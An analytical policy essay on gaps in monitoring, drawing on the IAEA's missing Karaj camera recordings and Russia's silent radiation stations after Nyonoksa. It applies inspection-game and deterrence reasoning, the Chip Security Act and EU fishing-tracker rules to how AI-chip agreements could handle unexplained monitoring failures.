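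The IAEA asked to see the cameras on July 9, got no reply, and asked again on August 12. Inspectors saw them on September 4, 73 days after the attack, at the offices of Iran's atomic energy organization. One camera was destroyed, another was severely damaged and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed the media without examining them. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were not among the remains. The IAEA asked Iran to find them and explain their absence.

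Iranian officials gave different explanations at different times. In September, nuclear chief Mohammad Eslami said the cameras were unnecessary because the other parties had broken their commitments, according to The Pioneer's *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*. AFP's *IAEA denies its cameras had role in Iran nuclear site attack* (2021) reported that by November Iran had told the agency it was investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras. In December, the atomic energy organization said the sabotage had destroyed the recording. An unnamed official had earlier said it destroyed the storage device, according to Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site*.

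These statements are about different things and could all be true. An attack that wrecks a camera can also wreck its memory, but some trace of the recording unit would probably be left among the other remains. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said he doubted it had simply vanished and called its disappearance "very strange".

A joint search of the debris in the first few days might have settled the matter by finding melted fragments or showing that there were none. After 73 days it was too late. Inspectors had to treat the remains as something Iran had supplied, under the Sandia rule for equipment that one side has held alone. Iran had an innocent reason for keeping foreigners away, since it was investigating an attack on its own territory, but that didn't make the evidence any more reliable.

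Iran's suspicion of the cameras also made the dispute harder to resolve. Grossi called the suspicion absurd. Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* (2021) reports his reasons, which were that the cameras were tamper-proof and that they could not send data out once installed. The second reason is a good one because Iran could check whether the cameras had a transmitter. But nobody can prove that an electronic device is tamper-proof.

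### How Iran let the cameras back in

On September 12, Grossi and Eslami issued a joint statement, and the IAEA published the terms in the annex to its report that day. Inspectors could service their equipment and replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran under seals from both sides. They did this between September 20 and 22 at every necessary location except the workshop at Karaj. Iran turned inspectors away from the workshop on September 26, which the IAEA called contrary to the agreed terms.

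The standoff lasted almost three more months. In mid-November the agency called access essential to reviving the nuclear deal, according to Reuters' *Iran still denying inspectors 'essential' access to workshop* (2021). The United States said it would call a special meeting of the agency's board if Iran didn't give way by the end of the year. Such a meeting could have censured Iran and upset the talks on the deal.

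On December 15, the IAEA agreed to give Iran a sample camera and technical information, which Iranian security and judicial officials would analyze while inspectors watched. In return, the agency could reinstall cameras by the end of the month. This was a good way to address the suspicion of hacking, because Iran could see for itself what that kind of camera could do. The sample couldn't show whether anyone had altered the camera that was destroyed, which by then was impossible to determine.

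Iran's spokesman denied that this was a new agreement and said Iran had authorized the cameras because its three preconditions had been met. Each government could therefore describe the outcome as it liked. Business Recorder noted two days later that the settlement did not include the missing recording. If the agency had insisted on an explanation before reinstalling any cameras, the workshop would probably have stayed unmonitored for longer.

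The recording was still missing in early 2022. On January 19, weeks after the new cameras went up, Iran told the agency that it would make the parts in Esfahan instead, according to a Reuters report carried by Sawt Beirut International (2022). International Crisis Group later reported that Iran had moved the Karaj machines to Natanz, where they remained under IAEA seal. The agency couldn't confirm whether production in Esfahan had begun, because Iran was withholding the recordings from there too.

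### What the gap at Karaj cost

The missing recording covered some period before the attack. Removing the cameras opened a second gap, from June 23 to late December, that no recovered memory card could have filled. The second gap was probably more serious. *The Wall Street Journal* reported, in an article that Masterson cites, that the workshop had restarted in August and had made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges by mid-November.

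Inspectors could infer some of what they had missed from the finished machines. On December 1, the agency confirmed that Iran was enriching uranium with a chain of 166 advanced centrifuges at another site, Fordow. Asked whether they came from Karaj, Grossi said that would be a logical conclusion. But counting the machines that Iran chooses to show gives only a minimum. If a workshop made 200 sets of parts while nobody was watching, inspectors who were shown 170 machines would have no way to know about the other 30 sets.

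In June 2022, inspectors removed the agency's cameras from a research center in Tehran and two centrifuge workshops in Esfahan, and the IAEA (2022) held Iran responsible. Grossi warned that even if Iran returned to the deal, the agency could no longer be fully confident that Iran had declared every centrifuge it had made since February 2021. The lost Karaj recording was a small part of that problem, which came mostly from months of withheld data and absent cameras, whose cause was never in doubt.

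### The silent stations after Nyonoksa

On August 8, 2019, an explosion during a rocket engine test near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed five employees of the state nuclear company, Rosatom. Radiation levels rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. American experts suspected that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

As the host country, Russia operates the seven stations on its territory that check the air for radioactive particles and send their data to Vienna, where the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) watches for secret nuclear tests. On August 10, 2019, the two stations nearest to a recent rocket explosion, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data. This was just before any particles were likely to reach them, according to a simulation the CTBTO's head had posted (The Moscow Times, *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After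 Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says*, 2019).

Two more stations, Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped sending data on August 13, as Finnegan (2019) reported in *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast*. A fifth may also have stopped, since Arms Control Today's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* says that only two of the seven stations were sending data by August 13. It adds that two more had resumed by August 20.

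Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". The organization's head, Lassina Zerbo, said publicly that it was working with the operators to address technical problems. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was confident that the responsible agencies had done their job but had no precise information about the transmissions, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says It Won't Share Rocket Explosion Data as Suspicions Swirl* (2019). Another senior official said that Russia didn't have to share the data. That may have been a statement of legal principle, but it was an odd remark if the stations had only a connection problem.

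Outside experts mostly suspected a deliberate shutdown. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, thought Russia probably wanted to hide technical details of the engine. The mix of radioactive isotopes in the air could have revealed some of them.

*The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) reports a calculation by the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress. He found that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to go silent independently within days of each other, and even less likely to do so within days of a nearby radiological accident.

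That is convincing evidence against independent failures, but not against a shared fault. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of seven stations is out of contact 5% of the time and that the outages are unrelated. The chance of finding at least five out on a given day is then about 6 in a million. If a shared network fault silences five stations on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, it is still about 17 times as likely as a coincidence. Russia had blamed the network, so the calculation ruled out an explanation that Russia wasn't really offering.

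The other evidence has to decide between a shared fault and a shutdown, and it points in both directions.

| Observation | If a shared fault was the cause | If somebody ordered a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest stations stopped just before particles were due | A coincidence | Expected |
| Stations stopped on two different days | The fault spread, or there were two faults | Officials extended the order |
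| Bilibino, outside the area the simulation covered, also stopped | Expected if it used the same network | Hard to explain, unless the order was a broad one |
| Two stations had resumed by August 20 | Engineers fixed the fault | The particles had passed |

The timing at Dubna and Kirov is the best evidence of interference, and a deliberate shutdown seems more likely than a malfunction. The best reason for doubt is Bilibino, a station so far east in Siberia that silencing it would have hidden little.

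Data from the missing days would have been the most useful evidence. A station that has only lost its connection can keep measuring and send its results later, while a station that someone switched off has no results to send. The operator's network records could also have helped if they showed that all the silent stations shared some equipment. Nobody has publicly established why the stations stopped.

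### What the other stations could show

Even with some stations silent, four international monitoring stations detected an event that coincided with the explosion, according to Bellona, an environmental group that follows Russian nuclear safety. The CTBTO has more than 300 stations, which also detect underground shocks and sound in the air and the oceans. The Independent reported that Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control expert, said the network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data.

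Detecting a blast is easier than finding out what exploded. The best information on that eventually came from Russia's weather service, Roshydromet, which published a list of four isotopes it had detected in Severodvinsk on the day of the accident. Pollack concludes that the isotopes confirm nuclear fission, the process that drives a reactor, but reveal little else. Publishing this list makes it less likely that Russia silenced the stations merely to deny that a reactor was involved. It fits better with an attempt to protect the design, or with a real network fault.

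The stations' measurements would have been hard to replace. Two of the isotopes on the Russian list, barium-139 and strontium-91, have half-lives of about an hour and a half and ten hours respectively. Longer-lived particles drift away and thin out, so inspectors can't come back later and measure the same cloud, as they could with uranium in a storeroom.

The unresolved gap did fairly little practical harm to the test-ban network, because a rocket engine accident isn't a nuclear test and the network could still have detected a test. It mostly damaged trust, because the CTBTO had lost contact with most of its Russian particle stations in the week when other countries wanted their data, and it had no quick way to prove why.

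### How far the comparison holds for AI chips

Ansari argues that no device can be made absolutely tamper-proof, so hardware for AI agreements should aim for the kind of tamper-evident assurance that the IAEA provides. The argument works well for chips in storage. If somebody breaks the seal on a warehouse, inspectors can count the chips and have each one sign a challenge, much as they would count and measure drums of uranium. They would also need to guard against chips being borrowed from another warehouse to hide a shortage, perhaps by checking several warehouses on the same day.

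Checking afterwards works much less well for chips in use. Uranium left behind a broken seal for a month still has nearly all its mass, whereas a chip that has spent the month training a forbidden model looks almost the same as one that has been idle. Electricity records may show that the chip was busy, but the operator can copy the finished model to a disk and hide it. A rack of chips with a dead recorder is therefore more like the Karaj workshop than a uranium store. Inspectors might later find something the rack produced, but they couldn't be sure they had found everything.

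The IAEA can leave many broken seals unexplained because it can check the material another way, such as by measuring it again. If an AI agreement used seals without a second method, its parties would have to argue about the cause of every break. For material that is hard to measure again, the agency uses two independent devices on every route, which is probably the better model for chips in use.

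A serious objection to this pessimism is that a verifier can rerun past AI work from stored records that match the hashes it holds. A successful rerun shows what the recorded job computed. In that respect it is better than measuring uranium, which shows how much is there now but not where it was last month.

But reruns need records, and often the record is what's missing. Nuclear material is still there after the camera watching it fails, but an undeclared job that ran while the recorder wasn't working leaves no entry to rerun. Hashes can't replace a missing record, such as the memory card nobody could find at Karaj, but they can help show whether a recovered one is genuine. If the destroyed camera there had regularly sent hashes of its footage to Vienna, the agency could have checked a recovered card against them without seeing any footage before the deal allowed it.

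Reruns are more useful if the parties treat them like an entry in the uranium accounts:

computing unaccounted for = most the chips could have done − work that reruns confirm

Suppose the half-hour gap in the example data center affected one rack of 72 chips. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, the chips could have done about 5 × 10^19 operations. If a second recorder saved enough data for reruns to confirm 90% of that, about 5 × 10^18 would remain unconfirmed. Some remainder is normal because chips often wait for data, just as a uranium measurement always has a margin of error. Even without reruns, the unconfirmed operations would be less than a hundred-thousandth of the European Union's threshold of 10^25, and the parties could accept never learning what caused the gap.

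But if all 20,000 chips went unrecorded for six months, as long as the gap at Karaj, they could do about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, more than twelve times the threshold.

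## How strongly to respond when the cause is unknown

Inspectors may never learn what caused a six-month gap covering 20,000 chips, but the gap is too serious to ignore, so the parties have to decide how harshly to respond. Cryptographers, economists and game theorists have studied how to balance deterring cheats against the risk of punishing accidents in simpler settings, and some of their results apply here.

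### When the risk of exposure is enough

Cryptographers used to assume that participants in a shared computation would either follow the rules or break them regardless of the consequences. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) added a third type, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but can't risk the embarrassment of being caught. Aumann and Lindell thought this described behavior in many business, political and diplomatic settings. Protocols for covert adversaries guarantee that honest participants will detect any attempt to cheat with at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor, but they don't prevent cheating.

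How high that probability has to be depends on what the cheat stands to win and lose. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of exposure × penalty > gain from cheating

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applied similar reasoning to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If the fine is 20 times the fare, for example, checking one passenger in 20 makes dodging the fare as expensive on average as paying it. Some passengers without a ticket are honest and have left a monthly ticket at home. Avenhaus reports that including them doesn't change the results significantly. But these passengers can easily show their ticket the next day, while an operator whose chip failed once for no visible reason may have no evidence that the failure was innocent.

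### How weak attribution raises the penalty

Detecting a violation exposes nobody if the operator can blame a malfunction. The chance that matters is therefore

chance of exposure = chance of detection × chance of attribution

Suppose the verifier detects 90% of violations but can attribute only 20% of those to the operator. The operator then has an 18% chance of being exposed for each violation. To deter cheating, the penalty has to be about 5.6 times the gain, compared with about 1.1 times if every detected violation could be attributed.

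The difference is greater still if exposure also deprives the cheat of its gain, for instance by forcing it to delete the model it trained. Aumann and Lindell make the same point about a bank robber, who has less to fear if he can keep the money after his arrest. The penalty then has to outweigh only the gains from violations that escape exposure. With full attribution, a penalty of 0.11 times the gain would be enough. With 20% attribution, it would have to be 4.6 times the gain, about 41 times the penalty needed with full attribution.

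The parties can't raise penalties without limit. Few governments would accept a penalty much worse than losing the agreement, and a larger penalty does more harm when the verifier blames the wrong party. Aumann and Lindell avoid wrongful blame by requiring that a protocol almost never accuse an honest participant. They call this crucial, because otherwise a cheater who was caught could blame an anomaly in the protocol. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol meets this requirement, but nobody can prove it for a data center full of chips with hidden defects.

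Repeated cheating is easier to deter. If an operator needs ten violations to reach its goal, and each has an 18% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure is 86%. This assumes every violation needs a new excuse, but a single known bug might excuse all ten.

Attribution also has to convince other governments before they will join in the penalty. In the basic covert model, a participant who detects cheating can't prove it to a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* adds a certificate that anybody can check and nobody can forge to frame an innocent party, and argues that fear of public humiliation would then make even a small chance of detection enough to deter cheating. Two contradictory log entries signed by the same recorder would be evidence of this kind, although they would prove only that the recorder misbehaved.

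### What it costs to end an agreement over an alarm

Some governments may prefer a simple rule under which any serious alarm ends the agreement. Suppose that false alarms of that gravity have a 5% chance of occurring each quarter. The average life of the agreement, if everybody complies, is

1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 quarters

The agreement would last five years on average, but it has a 34% chance of ending within two years and a 13% chance of lasting ten. If it covered five operators, each with its own 5% chance of a false alarm, it would last just over a year on average.

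The 5% is an assumption, but if cheating is rare, most alarms will be false, and a rule that treats every serious alarm as proof of cheating will mostly punish accidents. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) studies a game that likewise ends as soon as the inspector decides that the other side has cheated.

### Suspending cooperation for a while

A less drastic response comes from the study of price-fixing. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) examines how a cartel could hold together when its members can see the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that a member has secretly produced too much, or just that customers are buying less.

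In their model, the firms agree on a trigger price. If the price falls below it, every firm raises its output to the level it would choose without a cartel, which lowers everyone's profits. After a fixed time, they all cut output again and the cartel resumes.

No firm in this model ever cheats. Every firm knows that a low price reflects weak demand, but they all start the price war anyway, because if they let one low price pass, overproducing would become profitable and the cartel would collapse.

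Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices, in which the chance of a trigger is 2.5% a week and each price war lasts ten weeks. The share of time that the firms cooperate is

1 ÷ (1 + 0.025 × 10) = 80%

These figures are close to estimates for an American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI agreement that the parties suspend after an alarm. The table assumes that the chance of an alarm is 5% in a quarter when nobody cheats and 90% in a quarter when somebody does. It measures the gain from cheating once in quarters of normal cooperation, so a gain of 2 is worth half a year of the agreement. Benefits in later years count as much as benefits now.

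| Length of suspension | Share of time the agreement is in force | Largest gain from cheating that it deters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 95% | 0.8 |
| 4 quarters | 83% | 2.8 |
| 20 quarters | 50% | 8.5 |
| Permanent | Ends after 20 quarters on average | 17 |

Even the threat of permanently ending the agreement deters cheating only if the gain is worth no more than 17 quarters of cooperation. A party considering cheating knows that a false alarm will probably end the agreement before long anyway, so it has only about 20 quarters of benefits to lose. Reducing false alarms would therefore strengthen the deterrent as well as protect honest operators.

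Green and Porter list four features that an industry needs for their model to apply. Only one, a signal that is an imperfect guide to behavior, clearly fits an AI agreement. The industry must also be stable over time, which AI isn't. Firms must be unable to punish a suspected cheat without punishing everyone. A verifier usually knows whose chips raised the alarm, which gives it an advantage over a cartel, though a small one when the agreement has only two members. Finally, the firms must all see the same price. In an AI agreement, the operator holds the data behind the hashes and the verifier may have intelligence it won't share, so the two may disagree about whether anything has triggered a suspension.

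A more serious difficulty is that both sides could train models during a one-quarter suspension and keep them afterwards, whereas a price war has no lasting effects. A government that expected to win an unrestricted race might even welcome the suspension, in which case the threat would not deter it.

The cartel model suggests one way to reduce the punishment needed. Green and Porter note that firms do best by giving up some profit in normal times, which makes price wars shorter and rarer. A slightly looser limit on AI training might work the same way, since an operator with more permitted computing has less to gain from a secret training run.

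Pearce, in a 1992 passage quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), argues that applying milder punishments to more kinds of alarm is generally less efficient than applying severe ones to fewer, because a wider range of signals separates good behavior from bad less well. By that reasoning, the parties should save severe penalties for evidence that honest operators almost never produce, such as a forged record, rather than impose small ones for every chip that stops reporting.

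### Forgiving errors and admitting them

Game theorists have studied a similar problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A strategy called tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. If two players use it and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns retaliating until another accident breaks the pattern.

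Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared three remedies for noise using tournaments, simulations and theory. Generosity means letting some defections go unpunished. Contrition means that a player that defected by mistake accepts the retaliation without hitting back. A third strategy, Pavlov, switches its move whenever the last payoff was low, and it wasn't robust. Generosity was highly effective against players that hadn't adapted to noise, but contrition did even better against players that had, restoring cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation.

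If both players forgive one defection in three, an accident leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. But they also forgive a third of the deliberate defections they detect. With 90% detection and full attribution, this generosity lowers the chance of a penalty from 90% to 60%.

Contrition seems to have a smaller downside, but that depends on the kind of error. Wu and Axelrod studied errors in which a player means to cooperate but actually defects. If a technician mistakenly installs last year's firmware, for example, the operator can admit the error and accept an extra inspection. But if a tamper sensor is faulty, the operator has done nothing wrong and may not know what to admit. It could still accept the inspection, but a government under suspicion at home and abroad may find that hard.

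Tolerance may also be hard to maintain when errors are common. In *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, Ioannou (2013) simulated the evolution of strategies that were subject to errors both in acting and in perceiving the other player's move. As errors became more likely, the strategies that prevailed tended to cooperate less and tolerate fewer defections. Governments, unlike these strategies, can telephone each other and send experts. The simulated strategies also play many rounds and can recover from losing some, whereas one successful violation of an AI agreement might decide the contest.

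### Inspections with false alarms

Inspection games fit this problem more closely. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines them as models in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking. The usual aim is to find an inspection plan that makes compliance the better choice for that party.

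In the version that Avenhaus describes, false alarms cost both sides something. The operator complies if

chance of detection × penalty − chance of a miss × gain > chance of a false alarm × its cost

False alarms weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding. They also give the inspector a reason to stop inspecting. If the operator always complied, inspections would bring only false alarms, so the inspector would prefer to skip them, and the operator would then start cheating. Steady compliance therefore isn't a stable outcome in this model as long as the inspector can choose privately whether to inspect.

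Avenhaus changes the rules so that the inspector always inspects, chooses how sensitive its test will be, and credibly announces that choice. A more sensitive test raises more false alarms but misses less cheating. The inspector picks the lowest rate of false alarms at which the operator no longer gains by cheating, so the operator complies. But announcing the alarm threshold helps an operator cheat just below it, so the verifier has to include that kind of cheating when it estimates how much the test will miss.

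*Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2011) examines whether false alarms matter, using a model of a nuclear facility with two surprise inspections a year and a full inventory at the end of it. The longer a violation goes undetected, the more the operator gains. Without the surprise inspections, the penalty would have to at least equal a full year's gain to deter a violation. By the paper's formula, two inspections that each miss half of all violations lower this minimum to 50% of a year's gain. If false alarms cost the operator an average of 1% of a year's gain per inspection, the minimum rises only to 51%.

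Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that inspectors can ignore false alarms when planning inspections. An earlier model by Avenhaus and Canty, in which the inspector could wait for the first result before scheduling the second visit, led to the same inspection strategy and payoffs. But both models assume that inspectors clear up every false alarm and then know that no violation has taken place. Avenhaus and Krieger also assume that the year-end inventory finds any violation with certainty, and no comparable check exists for chips in use. The conclusion about false alarms therefore applies to alarms that investigators can explain, and is of little help with those that stay unexplained.

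Timing is another weakness, because an operator may have finished and copied an AI model long before the end of the year. *Timely inspection and deterrence* addresses this by setting a critical time, the longest a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. For the example data center, the critical time could be very short, because at the speed assumed earlier, its 20,000 chips would reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations in about two weeks.

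### Four policies compared

These results can help a verifier decide how to respond to an unexplained alarm. The verifier could ignore isolated alarms, penalize every failure whatever its cause, presume the operator is at fault unless the operator can explain the failure, or increase scrutiny in steps.

The comparison again uses a 5% chance of a false alarm each quarter and a 90% chance of an alarm when the operator cheats. Since some policies also penalize honest operators, the condition for deterrence becomes

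(chance of a penalty when cheating − chance when honest) × penalty > gain

The other assumptions are also invented. A verifier that ignores isolated alarms acts only after two alarms in a year. An operator required to explain an alarm can do so for 60% of honest failures and 30% of violations. A verifier that raises scrutiny clears 90% of false alarms and proves half of the real ones.

| Policy | How often an honest operator pays a penalty | Penalty needed to deter a single violation |
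|---|---|---|
| Ignore isolated alarms | Once in 70 years | 8.7 times the gain |
| Penalize every failure | Once in 5 years | 1.2 times the gain |
| Presume fault unless explained | Once in 12 years | 1.6 times the gain |
| Raise scrutiny by steps | Once in 50 years | 2.2 times the gain |

**Ignoring isolated alarms** takes little effort and works well against an operator that has to cheat repeatedly. An operator that cheated in all four quarters would almost certainly set off at least two alarms. But one that cheated once would face a penalty only if an accident caused a second alarm that year, which has about a 13% chance of happening. The policy therefore suits failures that could each hide only a little computing. After a gap of several weeks across a whole site, the operator could finish the forbidden model before a second alarm occurs.

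Penalizing every failure removes the need to settle the cause and gives operators a reason to buy reliable recorders and maintain them. If the agreement caps total computing, the penalty could simply be a deduction from the operator's allowance, equal to all the work the unrecorded chips might have done. An operator would hardly notice the deduction for a half-hour gap in one rack, but a six-month gap at the whole site would use up far more than 10^25 operations. A cheating operator would gain nothing by hiding work, because the verifier would count it anyway.

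That works well for caps, but not for rules about what kind of model an operator may train or use. The main objection is that anyone who can sabotage a recorder, including a third country or the verifier's own staff, can impose a penalty on its owner. Operators would also have a strong reason to hide failures that the verifier hadn't noticed.

A presumption of fault puts the burden of proof on the operator, which has most of the evidence, including the repair records, the spare parts and the staff who were on duty. Aumann and Lindell's discussion of computer crashes supports this approach. An honest participant can save its work to disk and resume after a restart, so they would find it highly suspicious if a crash destroyed the disk at the critical moment. The same reasoning applies to an operator that loses the only copy of its records.

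The argument is much weaker for hidden defects. Even a chip's maker often can't reproduce the fault, so honest operators will often have no explanation to give. Cheats can prepare one in advance, so the policy could favor them over honest operators. If cheats could explain away 80% of their violations instead of 30%, the penalty would have to rise from 1.6 to more than 6 times the gain from cheating.

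When scrutiny rises in steps, the first unexplained alarm leads to a request for more data, the next to a visit, and later ones to a joint examination or a second recorder. Pearce's argument against mild responses is weaker here, because an inspection produces evidence as well as inconvenience and, unlike a fine, can clear an honest operator. This advantage depends on how much the inspections find. If they could prove only a fifth of violations, as in the earlier attribution example, the penalty would have to be 5.7 times the gain.

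The main objection to this policy is that it is too slow. Three one-month steps would take far longer than the two weeks the example data center could take to reach the threshold. A verifier could also use false alarms as a pretext to see more of the operator's secrets, and a patient cheat could stop whenever scrutiny rose and start again when it fell.

Raising scrutiny seems the best default, provided that the verifier also counts unexplained computing toward any cap and acts faster when more chips are involved. If a single chip stops reporting, the verifier can wait until the next scheduled visit to check it. If a whole site stops reporting, the operator should have to restore independent monitoring within a day or two, or shut the chips down until it can.

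## Rules for reporting, repair and investigation

Before the first alarm, the parties have to agree in writing on who reports a failed device, how soon, what technicians may repair in the meantime and who has to explain the failure. There is no agreement on AI chips to copy from. The nearest thing is the Chip Security Act, the location-check bill before the United States Congress, which is meant to stop smugglers from moving exported AI chips to China and other restricted countries.

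The Act would control exports, not create a treaty. The American government would write the rules, investigate suspected violations and punish them under its own law. Chips inside the United States would be exempt, and no neutral body would settle disputes. The Act's drafters still had to decide what should happen when a device can't show where a chip is, and they changed their decision between 2025 and 2026.

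### Two triggers for a report

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025. It would require a company with an export license to report promptly if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place or had gone to the wrong user, or that somebody had tampered with it or tried to. Efforts to disable or fool the location check would count as tampering.

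The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28, applies instead when a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country that is under an American arms embargo or that the Commerce Department names. The department would have to take into account a reasonable time for companies to verify or repair the mechanism.

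| Event | "Credible information" (2025) | "Fail to confirm" (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A chip stops answering | No report without other evidence | Report once the repair time has run out |
| A reply is too slow to rule out a restricted country | No report without other evidence | Report once the repair time has run out |
| A customer sells the chip to a neighbor in the same friendly country | Report | Probably no report |
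| Somebody opens the server, but the chip still proves where it is | Report | Unclear |

The 2025 wording leaves out most ambiguous signals. A company whose chip has gone silent has no information about it, let alone credible information, and may prefer not to look for any. Under the later wording, silence alone is enough to require a report, and nobody has to judge the cause first. Nuclear inspectors apply the same principle by requiring a country to report a torn container no matter who tore it.

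The later wording would also produce many more reports. Suppose exporters track 100,000 chips abroad, and faults silence them at the rate estimated earlier for large clusters, about one chip in 2,000 per day. That is 50 silent chips a day, or about 18,000 a year. If owners fix 99% of them within the repair time, about 180 a year would still lead to reports. Under the 2025 wording, almost none of these faults would.

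A repair period of a week gives smugglers plenty of time to fly chips to another country. That delay may be acceptable for export control, since a stolen chip stays useful for years and a late report can still start an investigation. It is too long for an agreement that limits training, because in a week the 20,000 chips in the example data center could do 4.8 × 10^24 operations, nearly half of the European Union's threshold.

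Neither version requires anyone to preserve evidence. A technician could use the repair time to reinstall the firmware, and the check would then pass. On the most natural reading of the June text, the company would then have nothing to report. The government would never learn how often these devices fail, and nobody could later find out whether the firmware had been faulty or altered.

The duty also became weaker in June. A text dated June 17 would have required the Commerce Department to write a reporting rule of this kind, while the June 28 text only allows the department to include one in its final rule. The department would also decide how much repair time is reasonable and, after public comment, which companies the duty covers.

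### Kill switches and other objections

NVIDIA's main public objection has been to kill switches. The June 28 text has a clause that prevents it from being read as directing the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The 2025 Senate bill had no such clause and even ordered a study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips.

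The clause limits how officials may interpret the Act but does not affect their powers under other export laws. In practice, a chip that failed its location check would keep running while its owner investigated. A false alarm would therefore do little harm to an honest owner, but a smuggled chip would also keep running.

Representative Bill Foster says NVIDIA privately told him that chip-tracking mandates were feasible, but the company never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). His account is a fair answer to the industry's claim that tracking may be infeasible. The industry's trade association also called the mandates untested, and that objection matters more here because nobody has published how often an honest owner's chip would fail to confirm its location.

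Some industry groups also feared that tracking would hurt American sales abroad. Companies that support the bill rejected this in a June 2026 letter, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Supporters argue that tracking would make sales to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia safer, which could increase exports.

Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the on-site audits only have to be "periodic", so a company might know when to expect them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the criticism is sound. It also applies to a second option in the June text, periodic "attestations". In this bill, these are statements by a trusted company that it can account for all its chips, and they don't involve cryptographic signatures.

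Dummy hardware can also fool an audit. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an editorial in favor of the bill, describes a case in which alleged smugglers set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. An auditor who counted machines and read labels would have found nothing missing. The trick would fail if every chip had to sign a fresh challenge in front of the auditor.

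Congressional leaders plan to pass the Act as part of the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, gave it on December 3. The final text, which the leaders were expected to release within days, could still require reports of failed checks, merely permit them or leave them out.

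### What fishing authorities do about a dead tracker

The European Union has had working rules for broken monitoring devices for many years. Larger fishing vessels there must carry a satellite tracker that reports their position to national authorities, separately from their AIS transponders. The European Commission's 2011 implementing rules, Regulation 404/2011, set out what happens when a tracker fails. (The EU revised its fisheries control law in 2023, and the details here come from the 2011 text.)

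Once the captain learns of the failure, the ship has to report its position every four hours by other means. It can finish its trip, but after returning to port it may not leave until the tracker works, unless the authorities let it sail to get the tracker repaired or replaced. The owner also needs the authorities' approval to remove the tracker.

If the authorities receive nothing for 12 hours, they notify the captain or the owner. If that happens more than three times in a year, they must have the tracker thoroughly checked and investigate whether somebody has tampered with it.

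These rules work well when the cause of a failure is unclear, because the duties begin before anyone has to decide why the tracker failed, and a captain with a broken device isn't accused of anything. Keeping the ship in port gives the owner a strong reason to repair the tracker quickly. The limit of three silences works like an agreed fault rate for a single device, but a captain who knows the limit can go silent three times a year without triggering an investigation.

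The manual reports are the weakest part, because a captain who switched off the tracker can also lie about the ship's position. A patrol plane may catch that lie, but an operator's statement about what its chips were computing would be much harder to check. An AI agreement therefore needs a substitute that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. The port rule would be easier to apply to chips, which could stay off after stopping for any reason until their monitoring worked again.

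### Nine steps from a failed check to a consequence

Published proposals for AI agreements deal mostly with how to detect violations. Researchers have suggested following an unclear result with a rerun, an investigation or a more intrusive inspection, but Cankaya leaves the detailed procedure to others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty that provides for challenge inspections, which are visits that one party demands because it suspects another. These suit serious suspicions, but a verifier facing one failed chip needs a milder step to try first.

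The table puts the options in an order that an agreement could use.

| Step | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Operator | Report every failed check with its full result, whatever the cause |
| Preserved evidence | Operator, and verifier for its own equipment | Save the failing report, the software and the logs before any restart |
| Substitute monitoring | Operator | Use a second recorder that both sides accept, or switch the chips off |
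| Repair deadline | Operator | Restore the normal monitoring, with a record of every part replaced |
| Explanation | Operator, with records from the maker and the verifier | Give a cause that somebody else can check |
| Joint examination | Both | Examine the device together, or send it to a neutral laboratory |
| Challenge inspection | Verifier | Give grounds for visiting places that it doesn't normally see |
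| Finding | Whoever alleges a violation | Prove it to a standard agreed in advance |
| Consequence | Parties together | Match the response to the finding and the computing at stake |

The operator has most of the duties at first because it has the device, the logs and the staff. These duties don't imply guilt. If the verifier wants access beyond the failed device, it must justify the request, and anyone who alleges a violation has the burden of proving it.

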